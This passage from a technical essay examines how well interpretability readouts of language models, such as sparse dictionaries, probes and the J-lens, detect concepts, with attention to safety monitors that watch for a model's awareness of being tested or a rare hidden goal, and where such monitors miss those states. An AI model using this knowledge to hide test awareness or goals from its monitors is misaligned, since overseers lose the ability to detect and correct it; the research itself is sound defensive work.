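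The chance of confusion must differ from picture to picture, with a few easily confused and most almost never confused. If every wrong candidate had the same small chance q of beating the true one, accuracy with M candidates would be (1−q)^(M−1), and 92% at 100 candidates would imply 43% at 1,000, far below the 82% that Kay and colleagues measured. A test with 1,000 candidates can't measure the rare confusions that determine accuracy with billions, so the decoder's measured vocabulary is 1,000 pictures at 82% accuracy.

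These results also depend on averaging 13 recordings per picture. With a single recording, the decoder identified 51% of the 120 pictures for one participant and 32% for the other. The extrapolated set sizes for the second participant and for single recordings ranged from about 3,000 to 20 million.

Wrong answers tended to be pictures that looked like the correct one, so the choice of wrong candidates matters as much as their number. A formula from Zhang and colleagues shows how misleading results can be on an easy test such as pairwise identification, where the decoder only has to choose between the true item and one other. Suppose a set has 1,000 pictures in 50 equal categories, and a decoder recognizes the category perfectly but nothing else, so its vocabulary is 50. It will be right in 99% of pairs, because the other picture nearly always belongs to a different category, but only 5% of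 the time when it has to choose among all 1,000 pictures.

*Mind captioning* (Horikawa, 2025) applied the test to richer material. It generated written descriptions of videos from the brain activity of six people who had watched them, then compared each description with the captions of 100 videos. About half of the time, the best match was the caption of the video the person had watched.

In *Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment*, Caris, Jalouzot and colleagues (2026) recorded participants listening to podcasts or stories. Their decoder ranked about 2,000 candidate segments of speech by how well they matched the fMRI recording. The correct segment was in the top ten for about 43% of queries, compared with 0.5% by chance. But the segments start about two seconds apart and most last ten seconds, so neighbors share most of their words. The set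 therefore contains fewer than 2,000 distinct passages, and several of the top ten segments can be overlapping parts of the same passage. According to the survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), neither a larger candidate set nor a higher score of this kind is enough to establish that a decoder recovers finer content.

### What the vocabulary of a speech prosthesis includes

The vocabularies of speech prostheses have grown from 50 words to 125,000, but much of that growth comes from word lists and language models. One man who cannot speak because of paralysis has used two of the earlier designs. In one, a classifier chose among 50 whole words. In the other, he silently said a code word for each letter, such as "alpha" for "a", and the system assembled the letters into sentences using a list of 1,152 words. It got about 6% of letters wrong, and only about 8% in simulations with more than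 9,000 words.

The classifier chose among the same 26 code words with both vocabularies, so the neural signal did not have to distinguish eight times as many words, which would probably have been much harder. Without the word list and the language model, the classifier got 35% of letters wrong, and the median word error rate was 100%. In a separate test on single code words, it was right 54% of the time. With 26 equally likely items, that accuracy guarantees only 1.6 bits, about as much information as an error-free choice among three items.

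| Words the user can communicate | What the classifier chooses among |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50 whole words |
| 1,152 (over 9,000 in simulation) | 26 code words |
| 125,000 (T12) | about 40 speech sounds |

Users can draw on these large vocabularies, but vocabulary size is poor evidence of how many brain states the electrodes can distinguish. Verbal readers of language models are an extreme case. An activation oracle can write any English word, so it could report practically anything, even if the activations support only a handful of distinctions.

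### The same test on a language model

To run the identification test on a language model, a team needs sessions where the team knows what the model represents. It applies the readout to a new session, compares the output with descriptions of 10 candidate contents, and records whether the true one fits best. It then repeats the comparison with 100 and 1,000 candidates. If the true content is "this may be a test", good wrong candidates would be "this is a training exercise for new staff" and "the user is joking". A candidate such as "this is a recipe" makes identification too easy.

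The earlier controls also apply here. Each content needs several kinds of session, and the same test should be run on a comparable model that reads only the text.

The hard part is knowing what the model represents. Researchers have therefore looked for subjects in which someone can write a complete list.

### Coverage of known catalogues

Board games are one such subject. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) studies small language models that were trained only on lists of chess or Othello moves but keep track of the board position internally. The catalogue for chess has 768 entries, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. The catalogue for Othello has 128.

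*Catalogue coverage* measures how well single dictionary features detect the catalogue's entries. It is the average, over all entries, of the F1 score of the feature that best detects each one. F1 combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of cases detected), and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Readout | Chess | Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.27 |
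| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The probes show that nearly all of the information was in the activations in an easily readable form, so the dictionaries' lower scores aren't explained by information missing from the models. The scores for random weights show that part of the coverage doesn't depend on anything the models learned. Coverage averages good and poor detectors, so a coverage of 0.48 doesn't mean that the dictionary has 48% of the entries.

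The features did much better together. Karvonen and colleagues reconstructed the board from all the features that were at least 95% precise for some catalogue entry. The reconstruction scored 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello. A feature for a common arrangement of pieces can reveal where a knight stands without being a good detector of that knight in general. Because a dictionary can reveal a concept that has no feature of its own, counting matching features understates how many concepts can be read from it.

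In its 2024 study *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic checked which items from lists of general knowledge had their own features. According to passages quoted by Burget (2024) in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of the London boroughs, but a dictionary with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. For chemical elements and several other lists, the chance of a concept having its own feature depended on how often the concept occurred in the training data. As a rough rule, a dictionary needed about a million active features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a million tokens, and would need about a billion for one that occurs once in a billion. Anthropic thought it was probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features.

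Those models and dictionaries are now old, but frequency also matters in newer dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and widely varying frequencies. They gave four types of dictionary the right numbers of entries and active features. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features (fewer than 300) and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

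The type of dictionary can matter more than its size. Even when Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally common, one dictionary recovered just 3 of them, while another recovered 99.9%.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, offer an explanation of the role of frequency. They assume that a model builds each activation from a few features out of a fixed set. They prove that a well-trained dictionary with m entries recovers any feature that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all features beyond the m most common. On this theory, a larger dictionary keeps the common features and adds rarer ones.

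They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single list of numbers, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Their catalogues were hierarchies of word beginnings, cities and biological species. At every level of the hierarchies, average recovery was highest with one of the two largest dictionaries. About 70% of the entries in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in each of the five larger ones.

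Allowing too few active features may be the main reason dictionaries split general concepts and lose them, a long-standing worry about larger dictionaries. As the dictionaries grew, a feature for words beginning with "a" became a poorer detector, while features for narrower beginnings such as "ab" and "ap" appeared. The general feature recovered in the largest dictionaries, and the decline disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many features per text as the largest.

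The order in which a growing dictionary adds features is a problem for monitors, because a hidden goal that affects one session in a million would be among the last added.

### Estimating contents that nobody has seen yet

A catalogue of concepts leaves out any that its compilers didn't think of. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from those they have caught. They look at how many species turned up only once or twice, since a large number suggests that others have not yet been caught. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) states the idea in its title.

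Suppose a team runs a verbal reader on n = 10,000 sessions and it reports 400 distinct contents, of which f₁ = 100 appear in exactly one session and f₂ = 50 in exactly two. In ecology, where each observation is one animal, the *Good–Turing estimate* of the probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is f₁/n. A session can contain several contents, and for that case *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) uses an estimator of the same form for the expected number of new contents in the next observation. Here the estimate is 100/10,000, or one new content per 100 further sessions.

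Chao's estimator gives an approximate minimum for the number of contents not yet seen:

f₁² / (2f₂) = 100² / (2 × 50) = 100.

The reader would therefore report at least 500 contents in all if the team kept going.

The reader's mistakes are likely to be among the contents that appear only once. If it invented 40 of those 100, Chao's estimate drops from 100 to 60²/100 = 36. Neither method can count contents that the reader cannot express, because they would not appear no matter how many sessions the team ran.

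### Two dictionaries with 30% in common

Ecologists count the fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about 30% of the fish in the lake. With n₁ fish in the first batch, n₂ in the second and m in both, the *capture–recapture* estimate of the total is

N = n₁n₂ / m.

One can try the same with dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations, changing only the random starting values. Each dictionary entry has an encoder direction, which detects the feature, and a decoder direction, which the dictionary adds to its reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the entries of the two dictionaries one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction.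 They counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in each (1 means an identical direction).

For dictionaries with 131,072 entries, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, the shared part was only 30%, or about 39,300 entries. The estimate is therefore

N = 131,072² / 39,300 ≈ 437,000 features.

By this estimate, each dictionary would have found about 30% of the features in that block. But the method assumes that all features are equally easy to find, which is false. It also assumes that if two runs find the same thing, they divide it into the same features, and there is good reason to doubt that.

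### Rare concepts pull the estimate down

Paulo and Belrose's other experiments provide a check. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, two dictionaries with 32,768 entries each shared 42% of them, which gives an estimate of 78,000 features. If every feature had a 42% chance of turning up in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1%, of the features in one run would be missing from all eight others. Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries and found that about 35% were missing. Each run therefore had about 11,500 features that no other run had, and the nine together had more than 100,000 distinct features by this matching rule, so the two-run estimate of 78,000 was too low.

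Features that are easy to find turn up in both runs, which raises the overlap and lowers the estimated total. To see how large this effect could be, suppose that 39,000 common features turn up in every Llama dictionary, and that each run fills its remaining 92,000 places at random from a pool of rare features. For the overlap to be 30%, two runs must share about 320 rare features by chance, which requires a pool of roughly 26 million. The true total would then be 60 times the estimated one.

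There is some evidence that common features are easier to find. In Paulo and Belrose's comparison, the features that fired most often appeared in all nine runs, while those that fired least often appeared in only one. The pattern in between was less clear, since many unshared features also fired fairly often. Peng and colleagues also found that common features were more likely to persist in larger dictionaries.

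### Decompositions that are not unique push it up

Two dictionaries may divide the same activations differently, which would make a capture–recapture estimate of the number of features too high. Similarly, two maps can each cover a whole city but divide it into districts along different lines. Few districts would match, so a capture–recapture estimate would greatly overestimate the city's size. Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up the activations, and doubt that there is a single true list of features.

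*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that supports this view. In that work, the features that changed from run to run contributed little to the reconstruction and lay in small groups of directions that did recur. Such features look more like different ways of dividing the same content than like newly discovered concepts.

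Ghosh and colleagues' experiments show how much the overlap depends on the amount of training data. They compared dictionaries trained on fewer activations with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. The share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million training activations to 29% with 50 million. That increase would cut the capture–recapture estimate to about a fourteenth, although the language model hadn't changed and even the smallest training set gave reconstructions almost as useful to the model as the reference's.

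More training does not necessarily solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under several conditions, dictionaries trained on different amounts of data converge on the same features. One condition is that every dictionary with the best possible score contains the same features, in any order. If the activations have several equally good decompositions, this condition fails, and two runs can keep producing different features however much data they use.

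Other choices can change the overlap just as much. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier studies in which smaller dictionaries of another type, trained on GPT-2, shared over 90% of their features. With that much overlap, the estimated total would be barely larger than one dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, handled a single dominant direction separately and raised the overlap among the 50 most important features from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in affected models.

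Still, a good part of what dictionaries find seems to come from the model itself. When Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries on different collections of text, 26–59% of the features had a match across dictionaries, while principal components, an older way of breaking up activations, mostly had none. The study's matching rule was easier to satisfy than Paulo and Belrose's because it compared only decoder directions, and the study used embedding models rather than models that write text.

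A good description of an unshared feature doesn't establish that the model uses the feature as a unit. Many unshared features do seem to mean something. One of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest partner in the other dictionary was unrelated. The feature's description predicted when it fired with a score of 0.865 out of 1, so the other run apparently missed a real concept. But Korznikov and colleagues found that dictionaries whose directions or activation patterns they had largely fixed at random were almost as interpretable as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90.

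Nobody knows how large either bias is, and there is no reason to think they cancel, so 437,000 is neither a minimum nor a maximum. The overlap is still worth measuring, particularly for single features, and should be reported with the matching rule, the dictionary type and the amount of training data. If a monitor uses a feature to detect test awareness, the team can train a second dictionary and see whether the feature reappears. If it doesn't, the feature may be only one of several ways to divide up the same activations, and the team should check the monitor against labeled sessions before relying on it.

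## Measuring what a sparse dictionary leaves out

Even if every feature of a dictionary reappeared in a second training run, the dictionary could still leave out part of what the activations contain. The difference between an activation x and its reconstruction x̂,

e = x − x̂,

is the *residual*, which interpretability researchers also call "dark matter". Anyone who runs the dictionary can compute the residual exactly for every token. But it is a list of thousands of unlabeled numbers, and its size alone doesn't show whether anything important is in it.

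### Three measures of the residual

Two of the measures are the fraction of variance unexplained and the rise in loss when researchers substitute the reconstruction for the activation. Reporting this rise directly, in nats per token, is better than reporting it as loss recovered. Shi and colleagues note that some studies calculate loss recovered against an activation set to zero and others against the average activation, so scores from the two groups can't be compared.

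The third measure comes from circuit tracing, in which researchers graph how features influence one another on a single prompt, from the input tokens to the output. Wherever the dictionaries fail to reproduce the model's activations, the researchers add an error term so that the graph still gives the model's real output. The measure is the share of paths from input to output, weighted by strength, that pass through at least one error term.

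Shi and colleagues collected four published figures that all describe "dark matter" in some sense:

| Model | Quantity | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Activation variance explained | At least 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Activation variance that would stay unexplained however large the dictionary (extrapolated) | 18.6% |
| An 18-layer model | Weighted share of circuit paths that run through error terms | 39% |
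| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which the researchers found the circuit explanation satisfying | About a quarter |

The first two figures are based on squared distances between activations, the third on influences on an output, and the fourth on a count of prompts, so they are not four estimates of the same unexplained share.

The share of paths free of error terms also depends on path length. For the 18-layer model, researchers compared two kinds of dictionary of the same total size. Each feature in the first kind contributes to a single layer, while a feature in the second can contribute to many. The share of paths free of error terms was 37% with the first kind and 61% with the second. But a related score for single links in the graph barely differed, at 0.78 and 0.80, while the average path shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. If each step independently had a 78% chance of avoiding an error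 term, a path of 3.7 steps would avoid them all 40% of the time. With an 80% chance and 2.3 steps, it would do so 60% of the time. Most of the improvement could therefore come from shorter paths.

The part of a model's internal state that most affects its behavior can hold little of the variance. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split a model's representation of a concept into two components. The first combined a few directions that strongly affect which words the model writes, and typically held 6–7% of the variance. When the researchers replaced this component with the one from another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they replaced the remainder, which held over 90% of the variance, this happened in 5% of trials. The models are proprietary, and nobody appears to have replicated the result.

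*ReSAE* (2026) found a similar divergence when it replaced the activations of several layers at once. It trained dictionaries on what was left of each activation after subtracting a linear prediction. These dictionaries explained less variance than ordinary ones (78–86% in Pythia-1.4B), but the model predicted text better with their reconstructions.

### What remains as dictionaries grow

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) investigated whether a larger dictionary would capture the residual. They ran about 247,000 activations from each of several open models through published dictionaries, then fitted a linear map from each activation to its residual. On activations not used to fit it, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the dictionary. These percentages are averages across the residual's coordinates,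 so they only approximate the share of its total variance. A second linear map predicted 70–95% of the variation in the residual's squared length. The errors are therefore far from random, and a dictionary appears to mostly miss whole groups of directions.

For one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, they compared dictionaries of about 16,000 to 1 million entries, each with about 60 features active at a time. With W entries, the unexplained share of the variance was approximately

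0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317).

By this formula, a dictionary with 16,000 entries leaves 31% unexplained and one with a million leaves 22%. Reaching 20% would take about 16 million entries, and no number of entries would get below 18.6%. The 18.6% limit is an extrapolation beyond the largest dictionary measured, and Shi and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove other methods have any such limit.

The part of the residual that the linear map can predict shrinks as dictionaries grow, so it probably contains the features that larger dictionaries add. The unpredictable part stayed at about 12% of the total variance at every size in that layer, though it shrank somewhat in some other layers. Engels and colleagues found signs that it is a different kind of error. A new dictionary trained only on the unpredictable part left 59% of it unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable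 part, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. A better search for which features should be active reduced the overall error by 3–5% but hardly changed the unpredictable part. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable part isn't harmless noise.

Large dictionaries also tend to do badly on the same tokens as small ones. A team can therefore use a small dictionary to find where a large one will probably fail, and check whether those tokens include the ones where the model makes decisions.

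### One direction that dominates the score

In many models, a few numbers in the residual stream are enormous at certain tokens, often the first token of a text. Early feed-forward layers write these *massive activations*, which mark tokens that later layers can attend to when nothing else is relevant. A single direction, the first principal component, can hold nearly all of the activations' variance. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on middle layers of ten models and found that this direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

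If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, the overall unexplained fraction is a weighted average:

U(overall) = w · U(dominant) + (1 − w) · U(rest).

A dictionary reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, because any error there would be very costly in training. The first term is then close to zero, and

U(rest) ≈ U(overall) / (1 − w).

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction's share of the variance, w, is 99.888%, so all other directions together hold 0.112%. The dictionary leaves 0.037% of the total variance unexplained. This gives it a score of 99.96%, but it fails to explain 0.037 / 0.112 = 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

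Delisle and Tan's correction, which they call a bypass, subtracts the dominant direction from each activation before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterward. The table shows the loss increase for four of their models, in nats per token, before and after the correction.

| Model | Variance in dominant direction | Unexplained overall | Unexplained in the rest | The same, corrected | Loss increase |
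|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% | 0.081 → 0.074 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% | 0.089 → 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% | 0.115 → 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% | 0.080 → 0.078 |

Qwen's dictionary has easily the best overall score of the four, but the worst score once the dominant direction is set aside. The correction helps it far more than the others. At tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in both GPT-2 and Qwen only rebuilt the dominant direction. At ordinary tokens, about 3 features did this in GPT-2 and 27 in Qwen, so the correction freed many more of Qwen's features for other content. In the other three models, the correction mainly makes the score less misleading, and between a seventh and a quarter of the remaining variance is still unexplained.

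Even the corrected score doesn't predict how much a dictionary raises the model's loss. Pythia-160M's dictionary leaves about as much unexplained outside the dominant direction as GPT-2's (14.9%), but it raises the loss by 0.159 nats, twice as much as GPT-2's does.

This matters more for some published dictionaries than for others. For the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, which Engels and colleagues used, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction is typically only 1.02 to 1.05 times the overall one. Engels and colleagues also discarded the first 200 tokens of each text, so their results are probably little affected. The typical ratio is 2.1 for the newer Gemma Scope 2 and 99 for Qwen Scope. However, Qwen Scope's developers removed extreme activations before training, and leaving out the most extreme 0.8% of activations lowers its ratio to about 1.03. The same check is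 worthwhile for verbal readers scored by the variance they explain.

The dominant direction also distorts rankings of feature importance. Researchers often rank features by how much the loss rises when they remove each one. In strongly affected models, most of the top 50 features were pieces of the dominant direction that differed from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. With the ordinary ranking, the edit never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, without any retraining. But on simple detection tasks, such as judging sentiment, the bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

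### A fact that 99% of the variance can miss

In a hypothetical example, a layer's activations have a total variance of 1,000 units. The model represents whether it suspects it is being tested as +1 or −1 along one direction, with equal probability. This accounts for 1 unit, or 0.1% of the variance. The only other variation along the direction is noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. A probe that reads the sign of the activation along this direction is wrong only when noise of more than four standard deviations flips the sign. That happens about 3 times in 100,000, so the probe recovers almost the full bit.

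A dictionary reproduces 990 of the 1,000 units of variance, or 99%, but has no entry for this direction. The value along this direction never changes in the dictionary's reconstruction, so a monitor that sees only its features can do no better than guess about the suspicion, unless another feature correlates with it. Adding the missing entry would raise the explained variance only from 99.0% to 99.1%, and the other 9 missing units could hold nine more facts that each take up one unit.

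The suspicion in this example is common, so collecting more data would not necessarily help. The dictionary leaves it out because the suspicion moves the activations so little. If one direction held 99% of the variance, a dictionary could reach the same score by reproducing only that direction.

Three probes would reveal the problem. A probe trained on the original activations would detect the suspicion almost perfectly, one trained on the reconstructions would be right half the time, and one trained on the residuals would again be almost perfect. This test requires labeled examples, so it works only for contents the team has thought of.

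### Features that miss their own concept

A dictionary may have a feature for test awareness that stays inactive in many sessions where the model internally represents that it may be in a test. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. These texts can show that the feature responds to harmful requests, for example, but not how many such requests it misses.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) measures how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. A language model reads 15 examples that activate the feature and writes ten similar texts. The feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it. In a dictionary with a million entries for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 for interpretability. Of these, 82 (6%) activated on half or fewer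 of the new texts, and 23 activated on a fifth or fewer.

The new texts seem to have been fair tests. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

Average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 entries and 0.85–0.87 in those with a million, so adding entries made the average feature a less reliable detector. These averages probably overstate the features' reliability. Tian and colleagues left out features that appeared in fewer than 15 texts in a 2-million-token sample and features that needed a long context. This excluded about four in five features in the million-entry dictionary, very likely including any feature for a rare hidden goal. The new texts also resemble a feature's known examples,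 so a feature that responds to only one kind of harmful request can have perfect sensitivity and miss every other kind.

Features can also activate outside their apparent concept. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) found examples in open dictionaries for Llama 3.1, as well as features on similar themes that were hard to tell apart. The paper concludes that such methods often lack the reliability that safety-critical uses require.

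### Absorption

One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*. If one concept is a special case of another, the feature for the special case may also represent the general concept, and the general feature then stays inactive in those cases. Shi and colleagues present a small construction, from earlier work by Chanin and colleagues, that shows why training can favor absorption.

Suppose that a model represents "this situation is staged" on 10% of tokens. On a tenth of these, or 1% of all tokens, it also represents "the password file is bait". Each concept has its own direction and a strength of 1. A dictionary can represent them in two ways:

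| | Only "staged" (9% of tokens) | "Staged" and "bait" (1% of tokens) | Average total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | "Staged" feature active | Both features active | 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11 |
| With absorption | "Staged" feature active | Only the "bait" feature active | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 |

In the second dictionary, the direction of the "bait" feature is the sum of the two original directions. Both dictionaries therefore reproduce every activation perfectly. But many training methods penalize the total activation of the features, and the second dictionary has the lower penalty.

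A monitor that watches the "staged" feature would work in every case except the password file. The variance explained is 100% with or without absorption, and substituting the reconstruction doesn't change the loss, so neither measure can detect absorption. The construction doesn't prove that real dictionaries end up this way, because it covers only one simple family of solutions.

Gemma-2-2B provides at least one well-tested real case. A feature for words beginning with S had an F1 score of 0.81 but was inactive on the word "short", where a feature for that word was active. When researchers removed the "short" feature while the model was spelling the word, the score for the correct first letter fell by more than 6 logits relative to the wrong letters. Removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The effect disappeared if they first took the "begins with S" direction out of the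 "short" feature, so that feature had been carrying the information about the first letter.

Average absorption rates reached about 35% across dictionaries, and were higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. All of these tests concerned first letters, and the rates depend on thresholds the researchers chose by hand. Making dictionaries smaller isn't a good remedy, because small dictionaries tend to merge concepts that often occur together. A safer approach for a monitor is to find which other features are active in the cases a feature misses, and watch them as a group.

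### Dictionaries against probes

A dictionary-based monitor should at least match a plain linear probe, since the probe takes so little compute. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safety training. A probe that used only a few dictionary features did worse than a linear probe on the activations, although the team had expected it to pick up fewer accidental patterns and so work better on new kinds of jailbreak. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of research on improving dictionaries.

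Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested the question more broadly, with 113 yes-or-no tasks on text. They also made the tasks harder, for example by limiting the training data or mislabeling some of it. Probes on dictionary features did better on some individual datasets but worse on average under every condition. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

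Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the result by noting that a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. That is true in Shannon's sense, but dictionary features could still have held more information that a linear probe can use, and experiments were needed to show that they usually don't.

Sam Marks of Anthropic objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation. He thinks even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that work better on new data, so the experiment tests whether relying on a few concepts helps a classifier, rather than whether the dictionary found the right concepts. He thinks a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. He and his colleagues had used this approach to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender, without using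 gender labels. He concedes that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than they had thought.

A member of the DeepMind team replied that slightly worse performance would have been acceptable, but the large gap suggests the dictionary missed the relevant concept. The team left open whether the dictionary failed to learn a concept the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the probe combined many others. The distinction matters little for a monitor, since the probe detected harmful intent better either way.

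Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results concern concepts someone had already named, and that dictionaries are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified in advance. For example, researchers have used them to investigate which concepts predict how many people click on a headline, or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem.

This is a good argument for keeping dictionaries, and the DeepMind team also considers discovery the most promising use for them. The team used dictionary features to quickly find accidental patterns in its training data, which it then removed. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal such patterns too, so dictionaries should also be compared with a baseline when they are used for discovery. And a dictionary can't reveal a concept that is only in its residual. In practice, dictionaries and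 probes work well in sequence. A team can search with a dictionary and, once it finds a worrying concept, collect labeled examples and train a probe to watch for it.

### Acceptance checklist

Before relying on a dictionary in a monitor, a team should be able to answer yes to each of these questions:

1. Has the team measured the loss increase in nats, on text like that which the monitor will process, and reported it next to the unexplained variance? If the monitor reads several layers, the team should substitute them all at once.
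2. Has it calculated the share of variance in the first principal component? If that share is above about a half, the figure to report is the unexplained fraction outside this direction.
3. For each content on the safety list, does a probe on the reconstructions do as well as the same probe on the original activations, within the margin of error? If it doesn't, the dictionary loses that content.
4. Has someone inspected the tokens with the largest residuals and checked whether the model makes important decisions there?
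5. Does each feature in the monitor respond to newly written examples of its concept, including kinds that were not among its original examples?
6. Does each of those features stay inactive on similar but harmless texts?
7. Where a feature misses a case, has the team looked for a more specific feature that absorbed it and added that feature to the monitor?
8. Does the dictionary-based monitor match a linear probe with the same training data, on new kinds of session? If it doesn't, the probe should do the monitoring and the dictionary the searching.
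9. Does the report give the model, the layer, the number of entries and the number of active features with every score?

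## Measuring readers that answer in words

The entries of a sparse dictionary are directions, so someone has to work out what each one means. A verbal reader doesn't need that step because it outputs words. The J-lens lists single tokens, an activation oracle answers a question, and a natural language autoencoder writes a passage from which a second model has to rebuild the activation. Only the J-lens and the autoencoder have a figure for how much of an activation they cover, and the two figures measure different things.

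### The J-lens

The logit lens treats a middle-layer activation as if later layers would leave it unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured what later layers usually do to it. Their *J-lens*, short for Jacobian lens, takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text, and pick a layer ℓ and a token.
2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream there would change each number in the last layer's stream, at the same token and at every later one. The table of these effects is a *Jacobian*.
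3. Average the tables over many tokens and 1,000 texts. This gives one square matrix J(ℓ) per layer.
4. To read an activation h, multiply it by J(ℓ), apply the model's usual normalization and unembedding W, and convert the results to probabilities:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) h)).

Each row of W·J(ℓ) is the direction for one token in the vocabulary. An activation that points along the direction for "test" makes the model more likely, on average across many contexts, to write "test" now or later. If J(ℓ) leaves every activation unchanged, the result is the logit lens.

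When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens lists "spider" at middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the spider direction with the ant direction and left the rest of the activation unchanged, the model answered 6 instead of 8. On 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps made the answer for the swapped-in concept the model's top answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

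The tuned lens does worse at showing intermediate steps, because it learns to predict the model's output and tends to skip ahead to the answer. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) explains that if the model is thinking of a spider, a regression from middle to final layers picks up everything the model will later work out from that thought. A Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off further processing, so it shows what is in the stream at that point. Nanda's group needed only 25 short texts to build the Jacobian lens and replicate several of Anthropic's results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B.

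In roughly the first third of a model's layers, the J-lens mostly lists tokens that make no sense. These layers may hold nothing a word could name, or the lens may read them badly. Blank and colleagues (2026), in *R-lens*, show that the lens is at least part of the problem. Errors accumulate in the backward calculation through many layers, so they treated some of the model's nonlinear steps as constants. At the misspelled word "aganst", their version ranked "against" first at layer 4, whereas the J-lens never listed it at that word. At "Verona", their version ranked "Italy" first around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000th place. Most concepts that the J-lens misses in early layers do appear in its lists for later layers, so their version mainly helps show when a concept arises.

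The *J++ lens*, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*, includes the same correction. It also sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. The method then filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer, and it shows intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version. The absence of a concept from a J-lens readout is therefore weak evidence that it is missing from the model.

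### What "under a tenth" refers to

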